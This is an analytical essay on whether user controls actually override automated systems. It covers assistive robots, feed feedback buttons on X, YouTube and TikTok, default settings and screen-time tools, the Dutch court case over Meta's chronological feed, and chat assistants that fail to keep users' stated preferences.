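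Practice could change preferences in either direction. Kim's manual users improved over three weeks, which makes manual control more attractive, and the expert who tested SAPS at home preferred manual control. But one of Javdani's participants disliked the faster method at first, came to prefer it slightly, and thought more experience might strengthen the preference.

### Studies at home, and settings the user can change

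Only long-term use can settle the questions about fatigue and practice. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a study in which people repeatedly operated a mobile robot at home through a wearable device that picks up muscle signals. They used it for everyday tasks and ones personal to each user. According to the paper, relatively few robots of this kind have reached repeated home use, although some recent deployments lasted several days. Few potential users have experience with robot arms either. Only one person in Fischer-Janzen and colleagues' survey reported having used one, and two companies that sell approved arms told the researchers they had sold about 1,200 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Most disabled people who answer questions about automation are therefore judging something they have seen in a video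 or tried once.

The right level of assistance differs between people and tasks, and perhaps between morning and evening, so an adjustable level is appealing. Jain and Argall proposed one and sketched a knob, a slider and large buttons for people with different hand function. Collier's team later built an adjustable control. Their results show that busy users leave it where the designer set it, which is the weakness of any such control.

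Some newer designs try to avoid a separate control. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) reports that people using its robot, which could also paint, seemed relaxed about letting it act and stepped in only when necessary. An exploratory test with wheelchair users gave the approach some early support. *Control Without Control* (2026) goes further by proposing "implicit control", in which the robot acts by itself but adjusts to indirect cues in the user's behaviour. People would not have to give commands, but the robot would have weaker evidence of what they want, so it would rely more on the designer's assumptions about what a cue means.

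## Recommender systems: how far user feedback changes a feed

Robots that adjust to indirect cues are still experimental, but social media feeds have done so for years. When Martin pressed "Not interested" on a betting video and then watched nine more, the feed's algorithm had to weigh the button press against the viewing. X publishes much of the code its platform uses to weigh such signals. For YouTube and TikTok, the best evidence comes from outsiders who pressed the feedback buttons and counted the recommendations that followed.

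### How X ranks a feed

When someone opens the "For You" feed, X gathers candidate posts from accounts the person follows and from a platform-wide search for posts similar to those they have engaged with, according to the documentation for its code (X, 2026). Filters then drop posts the person has already seen, posts from accounts they have blocked or muted, and posts containing words they have muted. For each remaining post, a model predicts how likely the person is to like it, reply, share it, report it, press "Not interested" and so on. The post's score is the weighted sum of those predictions, and the feed shows the highest-scoring posts.

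*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the August 2026 version of the code, describes several adjustments made after this sum. For example, posts from strangers keep 75% of their score, and each further post by the same author counts for less. The system narrows a few thousand candidates to 50 and shows 35 after a final check for content such as spam and violence.

A user's dislike can therefore affect the feed in two ways. Muting a word or blocking an account filters out the post, whatever its score. Pressing "Not interested" affects the score, but indirectly. The published formula has a term for the chance that the user will press it again, but none for past presses. If Martin rejects a betting post, the next one loses points only if the model now predicts a higher chance that he will reject it too.

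The term for "Not interested" has a large negative weight. Social Media Today, drawing on a Business Insider reporter's reading of the August code, gives −43 for "Not interested", −59 for muting and −234 for reporting, against 0.5 for a like. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with Claude's help, reports that by early December "Not interested" had reached −55.72 and a like 0.708. These weights multiply the probability of each action, so one press of "Not interested" does not cancel 79 likes. People press it so rarely that its probability needs a large weight to affect the total.

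Here are three scores using the December weights and invented probabilities. Copying a post's link to share it has a weight of 20.

| | Like | Copy link | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess post | 20% → 0.14 | 0.4% → 0.08 | 0.05% → −0.03 | 0.19 |
| Betting post, before Martin's press | 30% → 0.21 | 1% → 0.20 | 0.2% → −0.11 | 0.30 |
| Betting post, after his press | 30% → 0.21 | 1% → 0.20 | 0.5% → −0.28 | 0.13 |

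The chess post moves ahead once the predicted chance of a press on the betting post passes about 0.4%. A small change in the prediction is enough to reorder the two posts, but the weights don't show how much one press changes the prediction.

X's designers also keep changing how much a press of "Not interested" counts, and they need no new evidence about users to do so. Mick lists five values for it between August and December, each more negative than the last. But the weight of a like rose too, so measured in likes, the penalty fell from 86 to 79. In the code Twitter published in 2023, negative feedback had a weight of −74, or 148 likes, according to PostEverywhere, a company that sells social media software. Measured in predicted replies, however, the penalty grew from 5.5 in 2023 to 8.6 in August 2026.

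The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in 2023 because it let people improve their feeds with a little effort, but argued that more explicit and intuitive controls would be far better. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X can store scored posts for three minutes and reuse them when someone refreshes. Anyone who presses "Not interested" and refreshes at once may therefore get a feed that X scored before the press, and may misjudge the button's effect.

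### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

Users can't tell from a published weight how many unwanted posts will still get through. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, measured this on YouTube for *Does This Button Work?* (2022). Between December 2021 and June 2022, it collected almost 568 million recommendations that YouTube made to 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension.

The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to one of five groups. In each of four groups, clicking the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback, such as a dislike, and in the control group it sent nothing. Because the button looked the same to everyone, differences between the groups came from the feedback and not from differences between people who prefer different controls.

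Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the volunteer had already rejected. Research assistants judged the resemblance for a sample of videos, and Mozilla also trained a model to judge it. Using the assistants' judgements, Mozilla calculated how many bad recommendations each kind of feedback prevented compared with the control group.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
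|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

People whose clicks sent "Not interested" feedback still got 89 bad recommendations for every 100 in the control group. Many of the 2,757 participants Mozilla surveyed felt that the controls changed nothing, but "Not interested" did have a small effect.

YouTube rejected the findings. Spokesperson Elena Hernandez said Mozilla had failed to "take into account how our systems actually work" (Android Central, *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*). The company also told The Verge that "Not interested" applies only to a single video, according to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*.

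This objection is partly right. Volunteers clicked a button labelled "Stop Recommending", which sounds like a request for no more videos of that kind, but the extension passed it on as something narrower. If "Not interested" concerns a single video, YouTube never received the request the volunteers thought they were making, and recommending a similar video didn't go against the evidence it had. But then the fault lies in the choice of buttons, because none of them let people ask for fewer videos on a subject.

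Hernandez told Android Central that YouTube deliberately designed its controls not to filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could harm viewers by "creating echo chambers". The Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues gives that worry some support, since a feed built from users' own answers contained fewer posts from their political opponents. But the worry hardly applies to betting tips, and viewers can already shut out a viewpoint by blocking the channels that express it. YouTube could also prevent far more than 11% of unwanted recommendations without removing a topic altogether.

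Tubefilter adds that Firefox competes with Google's Chrome, and that the volunteers chose to take part, so they may not resemble YouTube's users in general. This makes the exact percentages less certain for other users, but it doesn't explain the differences between the groups, because Mozilla assigned people to them at random.

### Cloned accounts on TikTok

In their audit *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (May 2026), Kaplan, Patel and colleagues avoided the problem of translating clicks by having automated accounts press TikTok's own button. They ran the app on simulated Android phones and cloned accounts by recording the viewing data one account's app sent to TikTok, then sending the same data on behalf of new accounts. In a check, four clones got about as many cooking videos as the original and far more than accounts with no history. The researchers could then make accounts with the same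 history behave differently and compare their feeds.

The experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs per topic and three phases of 200 videos each. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then watched every video on that topic in its feed and skipped everything else within two seconds. Cooking and betting each grew to 44.5% of the feed, and fitness grew to 38%. In accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of videos, and fitness and betting made up 1.5% each.

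In the second phase, clones of these accounts signaled a loss of interest by either skipping videos on the topic or marking each one "Not interested". Kaplan and colleagues first tried this with cooking alone. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them, and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no personal history.

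The accounts that pressed "Not interested" watched each video first, so TikTok received both a view and a rejection of the same video, much as Martin's feed did. The rejection outweighed the view, but these accounts pressed the button every time, while Martin pressed it once. In ten of the 15 full runs, pressing the button reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did, and the other five showed no clear difference. Real users may press it less often because TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

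In the third phase, some accounts resumed watching videos on the topic while otherwise identical accounts continued to skip or reject them. The researchers recorded a "relapse" if the account that resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its counterpart.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
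| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Only a large difference between the two accounts counted as a relapse. If the account that kept rejecting the topic saw 10 such videos out of 200, the other had to see at least 25 to meet the researchers' threshold. Smaller differences didn't count, so the ten runs without a relapse after "Not interested" don't prove that pressing it had a lasting effect. But there were 11 relapses after skipping and only five after pressing, which suggests that TikTok's system still gives some weight to a press after the user stops repeating it.

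### When a topic returns

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a later change in behaviour could override some users' explicit feedback. Whether this would also override what those users actually want depends on what they want by then. The audit used scripted accounts, which have no wants, so the experiment couldn't test this.

Two people could leave identical records of rejecting a type of video and later watching it again, but want different things. Suppose Priya rejects cooking videos while she is on a strict diet and starts watching them again when it ends. A feed full of recipes would match what she wants. Martin rejects betting videos because he is trying to stop betting, and watches a few again after a bad day. If his feed fills up with betting tips, it goes against a request he never withdrew.

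A feed has reason to follow newer behaviour because tastes change and hardly anyone goes back to cancel an old "Not interested". If it treated every press as permanent, it would gradually close off subjects that people had come to like. But watching is weaker evidence than a request, for the reasons that applied to Martin's first nine videos, and it is shaped by the feed, since an account can resume watching only what the feed still offers. The researchers kept the second phase to 200 videos partly to leave some videos on the topic for the third, so longer rejection might have removed them altogether.

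Kaplan and colleagues compared accounts that resumed watching a topic with accounts that kept rejecting it. They did not include an account that started watching at the same moment but had never rejected the topic, which would help to show how the feed treats old feedback. If the topic filled this account's feed and a resuming account's feed equally fast, the earlier presses would have left no trace, and the topic would have returned because the system had lost that evidence. A slower return after rejection would mean that the system had weighed the old presses against the new viewing.

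The two possible mistakes also differ in the harm they can do. If the feed wrongly withholds recipes from Priya, she can search for one, but if it wrongly resumes betting tips for Martin, he may lose money. A feed can reasonably bring back cooking videos soon after a user starts watching them again, but it should ask before bringing back betting. Refilling Martin's feed without asking would be an override, since the designer could have chosen otherwise. In the audit, this happened to one betting account in five after explicit rejection, but there were too few runs to estimate how common it is.

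### The 5% limit on screen-time tools

TikTok offers screen-time tools for people who want less of everything on their feed. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) compare TikTok's statements to European regulators about these tools with internal documents from American lawsuits. A complaint by the state of Kentucky quotes TikTok's global head of research and development as accepting "a 5% drop in stay time" from the tools among groups such as minors and excessive users. Product teams tracked the figure as a "guardrail", a limit that a new feature must not cross.

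According to an internal table, the top tenth of TikTok users aged 13 to 17 spent more than 242 minutes a day on the app. In the report's calculation, a 5% cut would take 12 minutes off that figure, leaving 3 hours and 50 minutes. When TikTok tested its tools, they cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. An employee commenting on the tests pointed out that these users see advertisements, so the company might lose revenue.

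The limit applies to a group's average and doesn't stop any one teenager from cutting down further. Suppose all the users in a group watch for the same time each day. If one in ten halves their time and the rest change nothing, the average falls by 5%. A tool that helped two in ten do the same would exceed the limit, even if those users had all chosen it for that purpose. TikTok thus capped how much the tools could reduce viewing, regardless of how much less people wanted to watch. Weakening or rejecting a tool because too many willing users had cut down would clearly override what those users wanted.

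The documents come mostly from filings by the plaintiffs and their experts, who selected them to support their case. Many of the internal statistics have no date, some predate TikTok's newer safety features, and some cover only American users. The defendants reply that they have not yet had a full chance to present other evidence or interpretations, according to Chapman and Steinberg, who cite a statement by Meta, another defendant. In its reports to European regulators, TikTok presents the tools as a way for people to manage their time. Its 2024 report names "expanded screen time interventions" as one of two key initiatives for responsible digital habits. TikTok settled the first of the coordinated California cases against it just before the trial in January 2026, so no jury weighed the documents there.

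### Feeds that take written requests

Since late 2025, several companies have let people describe the feed they want. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) introduces a tool for Threads, Meta's text-based network. A user publishes a post such as "Dear Algo, show me more posts about podcasts", and their feed changes temporarily. Others can repost the request to get the same change. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* describes a later, private version called "Your Algo", in which people choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days.

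Instagram's "Your Algorithm" starts with a list of topics the system has already inferred for each user, who can add or remove some. Instagram explains that its recommender stores posts as points in a mathematical space, with similar posts close together, and that language models can now describe a cluster in ordinary words, such as "men's fashion". Instagram launched the tool for short videos in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026. Social Media Today reports that YouTube has tested a similar tool and that X lets people refine their interests through its chatbot, Grok.

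A written request can be more specific than a button press. Martin could ask for fewer betting tips but keep the match previews, and the system wouldn't have to guess whether he meant one video, one channel or the whole subject. A list of topics would also let him see whether the system still recorded betting as one of his interests.

The time limit on Threads is a drawback for Martin. Meta's examples are a live basketball game and a television show someone hasn't caught up on, and a temporary request suits both. According to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, engaging with many of the posts a request brings should lead the main algorithm to keep showing such posts. A request for more of a topic can therefore have a permanent effect. A request for less leaves fewer posts to react to, so it gives the algorithm little evidence before it expires.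 Even with the longest setting, Martin would have to repeat his request every week.

Neither Mozilla's audit nor the one by Kaplan and colleagues covered written requests, but researchers could test these with cloned accounts. They could give two accounts the same history of watching betting videos, ask for fewer on one of them, and count how many each received. If they kept counting after the request expired, they could see whether the feed returned to its original state.

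## How often people change a default, and what it shows

Buttons and written requests change a feed only for people who use them, and on some platforms hardly anyone does. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 0.029% of Instagram's users, or about one in 3,400, used "Not interested". Meta reported this figure, and Chapman and Steinberg take it from the American lawsuits that also produced the TikTok documents.

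A low rate of changing a default is evidence that people are happy with it only if they know about the option, can reach it without much trouble, and find that it works and lasts. A company can easily read the low rate as contentment, reasoning that anyone who disliked the default would have changed it. OpenAI, for instance, pointed to the small share of users who still chose GPT-4o when it retired that older chat model.

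Suppose 40% of an app's users would like it to interrupt their long sessions. Of these, 37% know that it can, 25% of those who know find the setting and turn it on, and it stays on for 40% of those. The company then counts 1.5% of users with the setting on (0.40 × 0.37 × 0.25 × 0.40). It would get the same count if only 1.5% of users wanted interruptions and all of them had the setting on. The company therefore can't tell from the count alone whether the app suits nearly everyone or two in five users would like to change it.

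### What a default does to people's choices

Researchers can separate wanting an option from merely keeping it by giving similar people different defaults. In *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues pooled 58 such studies, with about 74,000 participants. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. If half of a group would opt in to something, an effect of that size means about 75% would keep it as the default. A company that saw 75% of people keep the default might conclude that they all preferred it, although a third of them would not have chosen it if they had needed to opt in.

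The effect of defaults varied widely between studies. It tended to be larger when people could see the default as a recommendation or as something they already had. The preset feed in a social media app fits both descriptions.

The true average effect may be smaller than published studies suggest, because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes in how options are presented, such as defaults, that leave people free to choose. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. In *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues corrected statistically for missing null results, and the average fell to 0.04. Their corrected analysis was inconclusive, however, for the group of nudges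 that includes defaults. Results also differed so much between studies that some nudges may work well even if the average effect is close to zero.

This dispute makes it risky to apply an average from other settings to an app, so figures from the app itself are a better guide. If the real effect of a default were 0.25, the share in the example above would rise from 50% to only 60%.

### Uptake on TikTok and Instagram

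One of the plaintiffs' experts in the American lawsuits compiled TikTok's own figures for three screen-time tools.

| Tool | How users get it | Share of users, January 2024 to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit reminder | On by default | 77–91% |
| Screen-time breaks | Users turn them on | 1.4–1.5% |
| Sleep reminders | Users turn them on | 0.7–1.8% |

Chapman and Steinberg take these numbers as evidence of the power of default settings. They add that between 20% and 59% of users, depending on the expert report, had told TikTok they wanted more tools for managing their time. Only 37% knew about the existing tools, and another expert counted seven steps to change the settings.

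Lack of awareness can't explain the whole gap. If wanting such tools and knowing about them are unrelated, between 7% and 22% of users both wanted them and knew about them, yet only about 1.5% had turned on breaks. The seven steps may have put off some of the others. But some people who asked for *more* tools may have known about breaks already and wanted something different.

The comparison in the table is also imperfect because the tools differ. A reminder is easy to dismiss, while a break interrupts viewing, and a sleep reminder arrives when someone may have decided to stay up. Many people might keep the first and turn off the other two even if TikTok switched on all three. A fair test would give the same tool to two randomly chosen groups, switched on for one and off for the other, and compare how many people in each had it on a month later.

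People can also have a tool switched on without using it. An undated TikTok study found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos that urge them to take a break. A company could therefore switch on a weak tool for everyone and report very high uptake, while barely changing how long people watch.

The reminder may even show that people do change defaults that annoy them. Between 9% and 23% of users didn't have it. If they had all turned it off, people who removed a tool they hadn't asked for outnumbered those who switched on breaks by at least six to one. But some of them may never have had the reminder. Chapman and Steinberg say it became the default for all users in 2023, whereas TikTok's announcement that March applied it to users under 18.

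Before Meta launched an optional break feature, it predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use it and that the feature would have no effect on time spent or revenue. After the launch, 0.4% turned it on. Because Meta had already expected so few teenagers to use the feature, the low uptake gave it little evidence about whether they wanted to spend less time on the app.

The forecast doesn't prove that they did want to, since Meta might have made the same prediction about a tool nobody needed. Meta's survey of Instagram users in nine countries is better evidence. In it, 38% felt they had spent more time on the app than they would have liked, and nearly 20% said they had a problem controlling their time. The survey wasn't limited to teenagers, and people who regret time spent on Instagram may not want the app to interrupt them. Even so, uptake of 0.4% is poor evidence that people were satisfied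 with how long they spent there.

These counts also leave out people who deleted the app, including those who never changed the settings and left because they couldn't control their use. According to another plaintiffs' expert, half of the former users in an internal TikTok study cited time management as an issue.

Joop's *Meta betaalt miljarden vanwege verslavende functies Instagram en Facebook*, which quotes a New York Times report, says that Meta agreed in an August 2026 settlement with 47 American states to end endless scrolling and set a two-hour daily limit on Instagram and Facebook. If users can lift that limit, the number who do will be more informative than the number who once turned on breaks, because everyone who reaches the limit will know it exists.

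### The Dutch case about a choice that didn't last

Facebook and Instagram normally choose posts by profiling, which means using data about a person to predict what will hold their interest. Both also offer a feed of recent posts from accounts the person follows, chosen without profiling. Until January 2026, Dutch users who preferred that feed had to select it again every time they closed and reopened the app or moved between its sections.

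Three articles of the EU's Digital Services Act apply to this design. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one version that doesn't use profiling. Article 27 requires platforms that let people choose between recommender systems to make that choice directly and easily accessible. Article 25 bans "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users or interfere with their ability to choose freely.

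Golunova (2025) recounts in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right to set a chronological feed* that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. Meta refused to change the design and talks failed, so Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam under a fast procedure for urgent cases. A Dutch parliamentary election was due on 29 October. According to BetaNews' *Meta could be forced to make massive changes to timelines in its social media apps*, the group argued that Meta steered people towards the profiled feed because it could show more targeted advertisements there, and that it hid the alternative "behind a logo".

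The District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, the court reasoned that people who choose the feed without profiling do so deliberately, and that they don't deliberately undo that choice by moving to another section of the app. It also reasoned that making people choose again each time leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. The court found breaches of Articles 27 and 38, and held that the constant resetting was also contrary to Article 25. It gave Meta two weeks to make the choice last and to make it easy to find on the pages where it was hidden. The penalty was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The order covered only users in the Netherlands.

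Meta argued that any order should lapse after the election, and also that it needed six to twelve months to carry one out. Fabbri points out that if both arguments had been accepted, Meta would never have had to comply. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended enforcement until 31 December, so Dutch users voted before the order took effect. The court accepted that the order required deep changes to Meta's systems, along with privacy, security and other checks, including approval by Apple and Google. It thought a temporary fix would save little time and carry greater risks.

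Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, though about 4% of users were not due to see them until mid-March. It appealed, but shortly before the hearing it withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, saying it would contest the finding in full proceedings. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, where Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. In May the group said Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly but does not reassess the facts. By August, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), Meta seemed to be complying with all the orders, and the appeal was still pending.

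The old design is an unusually clear override because the user had explicitly stated a choice and the app acted against it. The app lost the evidence of what the user wanted, like a music app that deletes what it has learned at the end of each session. When Meta changed how the app stored the choice, the same tap began to have a lasting effect.

Resetting also distorts any count of who prefers the other feed. Suppose 10% of users prefer it but get tired of choosing it, and select it in only one session out of ten. A company that counted sessions would find the feed in use in 1% of them. DLA Piper (2025) also notes that the feed without profiling lacked some functions, so people had to go back to the profiled one to reach their direct messages. The company's logs would show these users leaving the feed they had chosen, though they may only have wanted to answer a message. The courts did not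 rule on the missing functions, because Bits of Freedom had made no specific claim about them.

The appeal judges sided with Meta on one point. Bits of Freedom argued that many people wouldn't realise that a small "v" beside "For You" on Instagram leads to another feed. The judges found it plausible that users recognise the symbol as a downward arrow that opens a menu. That may be right, but users can recognise a menu without knowing that it contains a feed without profiling, and the judgment cites no test with users.

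### How many Dutch users switched?

Neither Meta nor Bits of Freedom appears to have published how many Dutch users have chosen the other feed since January 2026. Bits of Freedom spent months checking whether the option worked, which was hard because Meta introduced it in stages and showed different versions to different groups. Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the control they have gained. The European Commission doesn't seem to know either. In August 2025 it invited bids for research on topics including how often users switch to a feed without profiling.

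*Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) reports a survey of 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. About 20% said they would opt out of personalised feeds, and Germans were particularly inclined to. People who knew more about recommender systems were more likely to want to opt out, though this is only a correlation. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that fewer than half of users in Germany, the UK and the US knew that algorithms select what they see. Answering a survey takes less effort than changing a setting, so fewer people would probably switch in practice.

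Some people who switch may later switch back. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Three had turned personalisation off, because of privacy worries or to avoid getting addicted, and all three later turned it back on because the feed had become less relevant and engaging. One said he had used the app much less in the meantime and had come to appreciate the time that personalised results saved him. Because these three had tried both settings, their return is better evidence of a preference than the inaction of someone who never opened the menu. But it shows only that they preferred the personalised feed to the alternative on offer, and a less engaging feed may have helped anyone who wanted to avoid addiction.

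If Meta published the Dutch figures, comparing them with figures from Belgium, where the order doesn't apply, would show how much a lasting and visible choice matters. Low uptake in the Netherlands would support the argument from contentment more strongly than any figure from before 2026, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because the profiled feed remains the default. Meta could remove the default's influence by asking every user once to pick a feed, with neither selected in advance.

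### Corrections that the settings don't record

People give negative feedback far more often on some platforms than on Instagram. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of 2022 data on 27,000 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. About 29% of them had pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" on at least one video, a thousand times the share who used "Not interested" on Instagram over a longer period. The two figures cover slightly different actions, and the Kuaishou users in the sample watched a lot of videos, but a difference in contentment seems very unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

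Even the people who gave negative feedback did so rarely. Of that 29%, six in ten flagged at most one in 1,000 of the videos they saw, and over 95% flagged at most one in 100. The median user in this group watched 4,623 videos in the month, so one in 1,000 means four or five flags. De Toni and colleagues suggest that people flag so little because flagging takes several taps, while skipping a video takes one swipe. In 21% of cases, the person watched none of the video.

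Watch time is a poor substitute for the missing flags. It followed much the same pattern for flagged videos as for unflagged ones, so a system that used only watch time would have missed many of the dislikes. About 8% of users in the group were also shown a video again after flagging it, which gives them little reason to keep flagging.

Many people instead try to steer a feed through ordinary use. Of the 34 people Li and colleagues interviewed, 21 had marked posts "Not interested", but 20 had deliberately ignored or swiped past posts to teach the algorithm, 19 had run new searches to change what it showed them, and 14 had clicked on posts to get more like them. One talked aloud, hoping the app was listening. Twelve had stopped using an app for a while or moved to another one. One of these twelve watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, was flooded with videos about AI, and stayed away until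 the feed calmed down.

Li and colleagues call this *intentional implicit feedback*, because the person means it as a message but the system records it as ordinary behaviour. Some participants preferred it to the "Not interested" button. One woman worried that if many people marked a post "Not interested", it might not reach those who needed it, so she swiped past instead. The interviewees were mostly aged 18 to 25 and had agreed to discuss how they use these apps, so the proportions don't apply to users in general. But the interviews show that someone who has never changed a setting may still be making user corrections every day. These corrections can also fail. One participant searched for a new anime series to replace an old one, but the app kept sending her the old one.

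### The value of a control that people seldom use

People can value a control they hardly use. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast students' scores on a standardised test, with the chance to earn more for accurate forecasts. Participants could rely on their own judgement or use a statistical model they knew was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

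In a second experiment, people were about as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10. They seem to have wanted some say in the result, and even a little seems to have satisfied them.

This finding counts against removing a setting merely because few people touch it, since those who leave it alone may accept the system partly because they could change it. In Collier's study of a robot arm with a dial for the amount of help, participants left the dial alone in two-thirds of trials, but that doesn't mean they would have been equally happy without it. The finding about acceptance also gives designers a reason to offer controls that do very little. If letting people make changes of 2 percentiles increases acceptance as much as letting them make changes of 10, a company that measures only acceptance has no reason to allow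 more than 2.

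## Chat assistants that drift back to trained habits

ChatGPT's custom instructions setting lets people write standing requests such as "don't use em dashes". For a long time, ChatGPT kept using the dashes even when people told it not to, though they had become a well-known sign of machine-written text, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. On 14 November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a fix in a post that Digital Trends reproduces. He wrote that with that custom instruction, ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do!" heise online's *Sam Altman* explains that OpenAI had known about the problem but had been unable to solve it, so the override was unintended. The fix didn't change the default, so people who gave no instruction still got the dashes. Some who had given it still got them too, judging by the replies to Altman that Gizmodo saw.

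In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) measured how often models still use em dashes when told not to. Four models wrote 1,000-word essays under three sets of instructions, and Freeburg counted the em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Model | No instruction | "No markdown formatting" | The same, plus "Do not use em dashes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
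| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 was told not to use em dashes but still used more than the average of 3.2 in eight published essays by people. The ban was in the same prompt as the essay topic, so the model could not have lost track of it over a long conversation. GPT-5.4 used none when given the same instruction, which suggests that OpenAI could realistically have trained the older model to comply too.

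### Where the habits come from

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from the web and other sources, and picks up that text's conventions. Much of the best-organised writing online, such as software documentation, uses Markdown, which marks headings, lists and bold type with symbols. Freeburg tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained, and its ten essays contained 28 Markdown features and four em dashes. After Meta's further training, the model produced five Markdown features and no em dashes, so later training can weaken a habit as well as strengthen it.

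Developers then train the model on example answers. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) argues that the people who write these examples follow an idealised format, so models rarely see a good answer that breaks the usual rules. It tested models with requests for unusual formatting, such as advice with no lists or paragraph breaks. GPT-5 complied 73% of the time and Claude 4 Opus 47%. Reasoning before answering seems to help, since the reasoning version of one large Qwen model complied 58% of the time and the ordinary version 22%.

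For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained versions of a small Llama model on ratings from a pool of 1,500 people, then had 530 of them compare the trained versions with the original without knowing which was which. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied the odds that people would choose it by 1.57, and the trained versions wrote longer replies. They also flattered users more and did more to build a bond with them, and both traits were associated with higher ratings. The trained versions committed to clear positions slightly less often, but this wasn't associated with higher ratings, so the experiment explains length and warmth better than hedging.

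The penalty for moving away from the reference model can also carry older habits through this stage, even when raters would prefer something else.

### A preference mentioned ten turns earlier

Someone who dislikes jazz and asks what to do in New Orleans needs something other than the obvious answer. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a test built from 1,000 such pairs of preferences and questions. The researchers wrote each question so that a generic answer would probably go against the preference.

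The user revealed each preference in a plain sentence, by accepting or rejecting options the assistant offered, or in a passing remark during a conversation about something else. The researchers then inserted up to about 300 turns of unrelated conversation before the question.

With plainly stated preferences, accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30% after only five intervening turns. After ten turns it was below 10% for most models. Preferences that users only implied were harder still. The researchers also tried adding a sentence before the question that reminded the model to consider the user's earlier preferences. For questions about restaurants, three of the stronger models of the time gave these results:

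| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder didn't repeat the preference, so a model that improved must have found it in the earlier conversation. Most of Gemini's failures at ten turns therefore came from not using information it could find. At 300 turns the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, so their failures there look much more like forgetting.

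### How models do in 2026

Later models still lose track of requests. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, and found that they followed preferences less well as the history grew longer and the user's hints became less direct. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) gives examples from stronger models. GPT-5.4 recommended $349 headphones eight turns after the user had set a limit of $50. Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to answer only in numbered lists of three items, reverted to a paragraph of caveats six turns later.

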